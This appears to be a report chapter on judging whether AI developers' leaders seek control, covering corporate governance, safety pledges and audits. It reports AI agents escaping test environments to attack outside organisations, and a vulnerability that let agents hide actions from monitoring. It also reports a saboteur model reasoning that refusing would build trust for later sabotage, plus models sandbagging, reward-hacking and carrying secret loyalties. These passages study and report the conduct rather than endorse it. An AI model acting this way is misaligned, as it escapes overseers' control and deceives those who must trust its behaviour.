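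The trust's formal power over Anthropic's board allowed a founder to help choose directors. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts companies that someone else controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee.

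The rules for changing or ending the trust matter as much as its powers. Anthropic described the original rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could amend the arrangement jointly with stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this route as a failsafe against the trustees and said that the required supermajority would grow over time. It did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders couldn't judge how easily investors might override the trustees.

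For the listed company, NPR describes a way to dissolve the trust altogether, which requires all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. One dissenting founder could therefore save it. Suppose that in some dispute each founder had a 90% chance of wanting to be rid of the trustees. If they made up their minds independently, the chance that all seven would agree is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48.$$

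At 80% each, the chance falls to about 21%. But the founders have worked closely for years and would hear the same arguments, so they are unlikely to judge independently. If they always made the same decision, the chance would stay at 90% or 80%, far above the one-third at which imitation was worthwhile in the earlier example.

The shareholders' vote is the remaining obstacle. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether a model was safe to release. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, about $44 million each on average. If the directors appointed by the trustees delayed a valuable product or dismissed a popular chief executive, employees would have a strong financial reason to side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

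Being a public benefit corporation gives directors some protection against an unwanted buyer. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. That would help Anthropic's board resist a buyer, but it wouldn't force the board to resist the founders.

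### Leaders whom shareholders cannot remove

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust. Its head, Demis Hassabis, works for Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose management can replace him. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". On paper he has less power to do so than they feared, because he answers to Alphabet's management. That management ultimately answers to Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, who hold a little over half of all the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

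Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to its 2025 proxy statement. The directors can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then replace them. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back, according to The Straits Times. Shareholders' votes were not enough to change Meta's course, but outside pressure eventually led it to agree, in August 2026, to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

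Musk has voting control of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and The Straits Times observes that its listing in June 2026 concentrated power with him.

| Developer | Who can dismiss its leader | Who chooses those people | Known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The corporation's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned within five days |
| Anthropic | The board | The trust for most seats, the founders for the rest | No public attempt to dismiss Amodei |
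| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can elect | Google refused DeepMind more independence |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg | Shareholder activists failed to change policy |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The board | Musk | No public attempt to dismiss him |

The table shows how easily others could stop a leader, not what he wants. Google's and Meta's founders set up their voting control long before anyone thought their companies might build transformative AI, so it is poor evidence of what they intend to do with the technology. Musk's case is somewhat different because in 2017 he asked for initial control of a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI. His control of SpaceX fits that preference, though he had founded SpaceX and run it for years before it owned an AI developer.

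### Judging a structure before its first test

Suppose the legislator from the earlier example learns that a company has set up an oversight trust which its founders could dissolve. She guesses that half of benefit-seekers and 35% of control-seekers would do this, since control-seekers give up little by creating a trust they can dissolve. Her estimate of the probability that the founders seek control falls from 30% to about 23%. If she instead learns that the trustees blocked a profitable release and the founders complied, although they could have dissolved the trust, she might treat that like the sacrifice in the earlier example, which lowered her estimate to 10%.

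Such a test requires the overseers and the leader to want different things, and Anthropic's best-known act of restraint doesn't meet that condition. In April 2026 the company restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Gadinis points out that the trust and the founders agreed on the decision, and that they made it when they felt they were ahead of their competitors. The decision is evidence about the founders' judgement at that moment, but not about whether the trustees could have made them wait.

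OpenAI's board lost a real disagreement with its leader. Its defeat suggests that outsiders should ask in advance whether the overseers in any structure get information without going through the leader, whether they have a replacement ready, whether they can explain a dismissal in public, and how much money the staff would lose if the overseers won. Even a trust with perfect legal powers may fail within a week if it has no answers to these questions.

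Changes to a legal structure can be informative even if nobody has tested the structure. OpenAI capped its investors' profits and later removed the cap. Anthropic's published failsafe in 2023 could be used by a supermajority of stockholders, while the route NPR describes in 2026 gives every founder a veto. Each change has an ordinary explanation, since companies that need huge sums must offer terms that investors will accept, and founders who distrust investors will want protection from them. Timing matters, as it did with presidential term limits, and in OpenAI's case the attorneys general are entitled to advance notice of significant changes, while they can still object.

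## Promises compared with later conduct

A company usually needs a vote or a legal filing to change its structure. It can change a published safety promise much more easily, often by posting a new version of the document. Outsiders can still compare the promise with what the company later does, especially when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

### Scoring companies against their own commitments

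In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether anything the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 showed that they met each one. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

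The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. This commitment includes a programme to detect insider threats, which could also help to catch an executive inserting a secret loyalty into a model. Only Anthropic had published evidence of such a programme, so OpenAI came first overall without having published any.

Other points were easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the watermarking indicators. All 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they have to tell customers anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step in the right direction even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

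The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. Someone trying to infer a company's aims needs to know what it gave up to keep its word, and these scores don't measure that.

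Developers made a more specific promise in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would evaluate and manage severe risks. By March 2025, at least 11 companies had frameworks on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not done everything they promised. Meta and xAI were among those that fell short even though both are on METR's list, because publishing a framework was only part of the promise.

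The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company scored above a C+. The table compares the reviewers' scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0, with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and with the White House results.

| Company | White House indicators met | Index score, December 2025 | Index score, July 2026 |
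|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | 0.33 |

Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its overall score hardly changed and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers judged its framework the most detailed of those they read, though one complained that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also gained a member between editions, so small changes in the scores mean little. Still, a legislator who read only the scores would not have known that Anthropic had dropped the pledge.

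The reviewers' comments are more informative than the average score about whether anyone can overrule a company's leader. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives the board no power over decisions to deploy a model, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The average obscures these details because it also covers watermarking and bug bounties.

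Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its worries. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The point about control is fair, because Mistral's customers can run and alter its models themselves. But it doesn't explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, still had no published framework in June 2026.

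### Conduct that companies never disclose

A zero in the White House study means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company that kept 90% of its promises but published evidence for only half of those would score 45%, while one that kept 60% and published evidence for all of them would score 60%. This would be true even if the first company had good security reasons for withholding the rest.

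The opposite error, giving a good grade to a company that lied convincingly, is worse for judging intentions. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so it could make this error. Employees might expose the lie, but only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

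The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with varied outside testers. Then in July, during one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The reviewers' grade had missed this risk because they could see what OpenAI tested for, but not how well it contained the systems it was testing. They did notice a related weakness in the external testing of a model, which finished only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

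### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details agreed case by case.

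This promise is a weaker signal than it looks. A control-seeker who kept it would give up almost everything he wanted, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and safety-conscious. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He may well be right, but if nobody's safety work is good enough, no rival qualifies and OpenAI never has to stand aside. The promise also doesn't apply while OpenAI believes it is ahead.

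As far as is known, no rival has triggered the pledge in OpenAI's charter, so OpenAI has not had to act on it. The company's April 2026 principles leave the pledge out, as Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In them, OpenAI describes itself as a much larger force in the world than it used to be, and expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. But OpenAI has not repealed the charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, counts the pledge among the commitments that survived the restructuring.

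An actor seeking broad benefit could reasonably abandon the pledge because it prefers several competing developers. Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says that nobody should have the ring. If OpenAI put its staff and computing power behind the leading project, fewer people would control the technology, and there might be no close competitor left to check them.

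OpenAI doesn't appear to have given this as its reason for leaving the pledge out, and competition is a simpler explanation. By November 2026 it was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and investors paying that price would not want to hear that it might stop competing. OpenAI could make the promise informative again by letting an outside body decide when a rival had met the conditions.

### The pledges to pause

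Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened this to a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what Anthropic's competitors were doing. The change let Anthropic avoid having to stop while others continued, but the company lost some credibility. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to restore the pledge.

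Other developers made similar changes. According to the index, OpenAI's framework now leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its commitment to pause, and Meta has weakened its own. All four companies have dropped or weakened similar promises, even though they differ widely in who can overrule their leaders, so competition among them explains the changes better than any one leader's personal ambition.

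The earlier theory supports the same conclusion, because pausing alone could set back a benefit-seeker as much as a control-seeker. A benefit-seeker might also believe that a pause would let less careful people take the lead. If 80% of control-seekers and 70% of benefit-seekers would drop such a pledge under these conditions, the legislator's estimate of the probability that the company's leaders seek control would rise only from 30% to about 33%.

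Anthropic could rewrite its policy without an outsider's consent, so its pledge was revocable from the start, and anyone who trusted the company because of the pledge trusted it too much. The companies also weakened their pledges as their models were becoming more capable and the pledges were becoming more likely to require a pause.

Some insiders think competition is no excuse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best. Coxon's alarm is probably sincere, since he gave up his job over it. His account is evidence that the companies are racing, but leaders would race whether they wanted control or feared losing to somebody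 worse.

A company that blames its rivals for how fast it develops AI can show that it is sincere by accepting a pause that binds both it and them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a pause if the other developers stopped too.

### What the companies did when their agents escaped

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for the other. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

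In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and others found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. The company says it fixed the weaknesses and blocked internet access before it resumed training on 1 October. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements would have thought training was still paused.

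Eleven days is more than a fifth of the seven weeks for which the leading model typically keeps its lead, so the pause was a small but real sacrifice. The best explanations are caution and concern about lawsuits and customers, but neither motive distinguishes the two types of actor. A founder who wants to rule through an army of AI agents needs them to obey him, so he would be at least as alarmed as anyone else to find them organising an attack without his knowledge. If 90% of each type would pause after such an incident, the legislator's estimate stays at 30%.

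She can learn more from how OpenAI treated outsiders. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, reviewed the company's internal systems and published what they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they described several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A control-seeker has more to fear from such a review. If he were half as likely as a benefit-seeker to let reviewers in and let them publish, her estimate would fall from 30% to about 18%. It should probably fall by less, because this was a pilot review. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

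OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It is hard to judge whether it told them soon enough, because it had never set a deadline. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, that he wanted one, and that other developers lacked one too. Weeks of silence could mean that a company is still working out what happened or that it hopes nobody will notice. If OpenAI promised to notify everyone affected within, say, three days, outsiders could at least tell when it had broken that promise.

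Anthropic's record over the same summer is similar. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. At the end of August it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already dropped its pledge to pause, so a company that drops a promise may still do what it promised. Caution is again the best explanation, but a control-seeker would have had the same reason to stop. The disclosure is harder to interpret because it came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement had prompted people to look for such incidents, and a company that expects others to find an incident has good reason to report it first.

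### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI had not specifically promised to withhold such a model, so this was a voluntary sacrifice. It lasted less than two months, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

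The delay may still have been expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of agents' work at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If GPT-6.1 had offered even part of that improvement, OpenAI gave up sales by withholding it. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait as well as safety reasons, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a defective product and another incident would have come at a bad time for a company trying to raise money.

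Competition probably influenced how long OpenAI waited. Outsiders could judge this better if they had results showing how well each model stays within its authority, since OpenAI gave a fault in this area as its reason for waiting. If GPT-6.2 is much better than the earlier model, the company waited until it had solved the problem. If it is only slightly better, the company may have been more worried about its rival.

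The new model is also the first that OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning its ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The release creates a risk of misuse, but it is also weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants to keep such capabilities to itself. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had already revealed in September that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, and customers cannot compare what they buy with what the company keeps for its own use.

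## The AI systems: whom they obey and who may use them

An actor who wants lasting control of transformative AI needs systems that will obey him when others object, and he benefits from keeping the strongest ones to himself. Outsiders can look for signs of both. Companies publish rules for how their models should behave, auditors can test models for hidden aims, and customers know which models they can't buy.

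### Rules for refusing the company

The most explicit rule is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", and compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It also counts an illegitimate seizure of power by Anthropic or its employees among the most catastrophic outcomes. A model that did refuse such requests would restore some of the protection that people lose when obedient machines replace soldiers and civil servants. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, credits Anthropic with tackling hard problems that its competitors have largely ignored.

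OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI says it will not let people use its models to erode participation in civic processes. This is a promise about how OpenAI will let people use its models, whereas Anthropic's rule requires the model to refuse Anthropic itself. The same version of the *Model Spec* forbids the models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. One of the document's three aims is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A model that took this aim too far might help hide the company's misconduct.

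Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list kinds of harmful content that the app should avoid. xAI has published the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, Grok. Neither is a comparable account of when a model should refuse the people who built it.

Such rules are easy to publish, so they are weak evidence of what a company wants. Klaassen and Schroeder argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* (2026) that Anthropic's appeals to constitutionalism risk obscuring who has the power to shape Claude's behaviour and who is accountable for it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) also questions whether constitutions written by companies can check concentrated power. Its title recalls eighteenth-century monarchs who reformed their countries' laws but kept the power to change them.

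Anthropic can retrain Claude or shut it down, and it asks Claude not to resist, for the good reason that people might otherwise be unable to correct a model with faulty values. But a leader whose order Claude refused could then have it retrained until it complied. Retraining would require other people's help and leave records, so Claude's refusal would still make a seizure of power slower and easier to notice, if someone the leader doesn't control can see the training.

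The rules also may not cover the models he would use. Anthropic says that its constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions using a "helpful-only" Claude, a version without the usual training to refuse. Researchers have legitimate uses for such a model, but anyone who controls it can ask for things that the public version would decline. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) found that an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to know more about Anthropic's work, misbehaved more in tests than the version on sale.

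Outsiders can ask a public model to help with a coup and see whether it refuses. That tells them little about what the company's own staff can use, and a model may also break its rules by accident. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Model Spec is partly a target and that the company's models do not yet follow it perfectly. To check whether training follows the published rules, outsiders would need to see the training records and confirm that their list of the models in use was complete. None of the four companies lets the public do this.

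### When Grok consulted its owner's opinions

In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval and that the company had reversed it. In May, Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

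In July, people noticed that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The company then instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

These explanations may be true. Someone trying to build a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, is unlikely to choose one that users could see in the model's searches. All three episodes favoured Musk or his opinions, but an employee hoping to please him could have made the first two changes without being asked. The episodes are therefore weak evidence about what Musk wants.

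They are better evidence about xAI's controls. If the company's account is right, twice in three months one person was able to change Grok's answers to the public without anyone else's agreement. An executive could presumably have done the same. Forethought recommends requiring several people's permission for such changes, and xAI's remedy in May was a step towards that.

Publishing the instructions was useful too, because anyone can now look for a line like the one users found in February. Published instructions would not expose behaviour like Grok 4's if it came from what the model had learned. The July episode shows that a model can favour its owner without anyone planning it. An auditor who finds a model favouring a chief executive will need a record of who changed what before concluding that he intended it.

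### Whether auditors can find a hidden aim

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with a loyalty a company writes into its published rules. A secret loyalty is designed to escape both, so someone has to find it in the model.

Forethought bases its case for giving auditors full access partly on Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

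In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, often failing because it settled on an early guess and stopped looking. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, an agent examining the model's internal workings suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data mattered most. The researchers had also used this problem while developing the agents, so the 42% figure may overstate the agents' ability.

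Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it rarely admitted to, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs, even with ten guesses per run. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved it by much.

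The best tools in this experiment generated many varied prompts, and tools for looking inside the models generally helped less. The investigator had no access to training data and often made poor use of the evidence from its tools, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 2025 game. An auditor therefore benefits from access to a model's inner workings only to the extent that it can interpret them.

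A clean result from such an audit should reassure people only slightly. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty. An audit that would find one 58% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.42}{0.05 \times 0.42 + 0.95} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2%. If the audit would find a loyalty only 22% of the time, the chance is still about 4%. A company that announces a clean audit without saying how often the same method catches known cases has told her very little.

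Loyalties that appear only in rare circumstances are even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested seven fairly small models that secretly favoured one politician. They questioned the models in five ways, with 30 answers for each. When the auditors did not know whom the models favoured, none of 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what triggered it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of answers on one model, but no method exceeded about 3% on three of the others.

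These results are a little more encouraging for someone auditing an AI company than they look, because she could start with the obvious suspects, such as the founders, the chief executive and the head of state, and ask the same questions many times. But she would also have to guess which circumstances trigger the loyalty. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 200 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

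Searching the training data worked better. The researchers had planted between one in three and five in seven of the examples that an AI monitor rated most suspicious, though there were only a handful of these examples. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this check too. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends both auditing the training data and examining the model's inner workings, and repeating the tests at every stage of training. A company must open its training records to allow this, and a control-seeker with something to hide would be much less willing to do that than to let auditors chat with a finished model.

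Auditors do well when a model doesn't try to hide its sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues gave a researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. With the help of an automated auditor, he classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three sabotaging models, because its summary of about 2,100 conversations made the incriminating ones hard to notice. The researcher found those conversations by reading the ones with the most worrying scores.

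In one conversation, an employee claiming emergency authority ordered a saboteur model to release another model without permission. The saboteur refused, but it had written in its reasoning that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. Good conduct by a model under test can therefore be weak evidence of its intentions, as it can be for a patient control-seeker.

Auditors can also accuse the wrong model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had one team build models that deliberately underperformed in tests and another try to identify them. In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues report that the auditors, after spending up to 240 hours on the problem, thought each of the three innocent models was more than 90% likely to be underperforming on purpose. They thought a guilty one was only 25%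 likely to be, and called it the only model that anyone should deploy. An accusation that a company has built a disloyal model therefore needs strong evidence too, particularly if it comes from a rival or from a government that wants to take over the company.

Newer systems have not made the problem easier. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes a model deliberately trained to cheat for high scores. The model took part in unauthorised attacks in every simulation of the recent hacking incidents, yet ordinary tests of its behaviour gave little sign that anything was wrong. The researchers expect auditors to need new techniques, perhaps ones that look inside the model.

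### Models that only a few people may use

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. It gave the model to selected partners so they could repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra widely, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

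A company might withhold a hacking tool out of caution or because it wants to keep the tool for itself, so the decision alone should leave the legislator's estimate close to 30%. She can learn more from how the company applies the restriction.

| Question | A cautious developer | A control-seeker | Mythos Preview | Astra's full cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipients? | Would let outsiders help choose | Insists on choosing alone | Anthropic | OpenAI |
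| Are rivals and overseers included? | Yes, if they can keep it secure | Only allies | Google and Microsoft were partners, and METR tested an early version | The AI Security Institute tested it |
| Does the company limit its own use? | Yes, including its executives' use | Exempts its leaders | Unclear | It paused some internal work in August |
| When does the restriction end? | When it meets a published condition | When the company decides | Anthropic set no date | OpenAI plans to widen access |

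Sharing the model with Google, a competitor, is only weak evidence that Anthropic isn't seeking control, because Google also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and runs software on which much of the world depends. If 60% of benefit-seekers and 40% of control-seekers would have included Google, the legislator's estimate falls only from 30% to about 22%. Sharing the model with a competitor that had no stake in Anthropic would have been stronger evidence.

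OpenAI's treatment of overseers is more informative. The AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off and published unflattering results. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model. A control-seeker would have good reason to keep out a government body that could publish such a finding. But the institute can't require OpenAI to act on its findings, so letting it in was less of a sacrifice than accepting a veto.

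The two restrictions also differ in scope. OpenAI withheld one dangerous ability and sold the rest, while Anthropic withheld the entire model from everyone but its partners, who therefore also gained any advantage it gave them in ordinary work. Anthropic may have had no choice if its filters could not yet reliably block hacking. A developer could support that explanation by publishing tests of its filters and releasing the harmless abilities once the filters worked.

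Cotra wants developers to sell whatever AI they use themselves, because restrictions on customers do not bind the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed about their internal use of AI. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour. The companies have acknowledged that they use their strongest AI internally before outsiders get it. Anthropic expects that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself".

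Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly that AI agents with bad aims could corrupt the next generation of models, but their figures are just as relevant to a leader with bad aims. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week. People review about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. If an executive asked the agents for something improper, whether anyone found out would depend almost entirely on the monitors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to a company's training systems could compromise those too. Its proposed remedies include getting monitoring tools from an independent source and applying the same access controls to executives as to everyone else.

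OpenAI has shown that a company can limit its own use of a model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that in August the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Someone seeking control might do the same to keep staff from misusing the model, so it would help to know whether the pause also applied to OpenAI's executives. An outside evaluator with access to the usage logs could check this.

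It would also help if developers said in advance what would end a restriction. For example, Anthropic could have promised to widen access once its partners had repaired the most serious weaknesses that Mythos Preview found, and let one of those partners judge when the repairs were finished. If the company still didn't widen access after that, caution about those weaknesses would no longer explain the restriction.

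## What developers ask of lawmakers, and the 2026 call to slow down together

A developer can favour regulation in general and still oppose every bill that would burden it, so its position on particular bills is better evidence of its aims. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers test their models and write safety plans, and argued that such rules belonged to the federal government. Congress had passed none, so blocking the bill left OpenAI without such rules at either the state or federal level.

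Anthropic first asked California to weaken the parts of SB 1047 that would have applied before any harm occurred, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder successor that became law. Amodei also campaigned that year against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

Companies can leave unpopular opposition to a trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The association says that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, an estimate based on its own assumptions. The association's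 position is weak evidence of what any single member wants, though a member that disagreed could say so.

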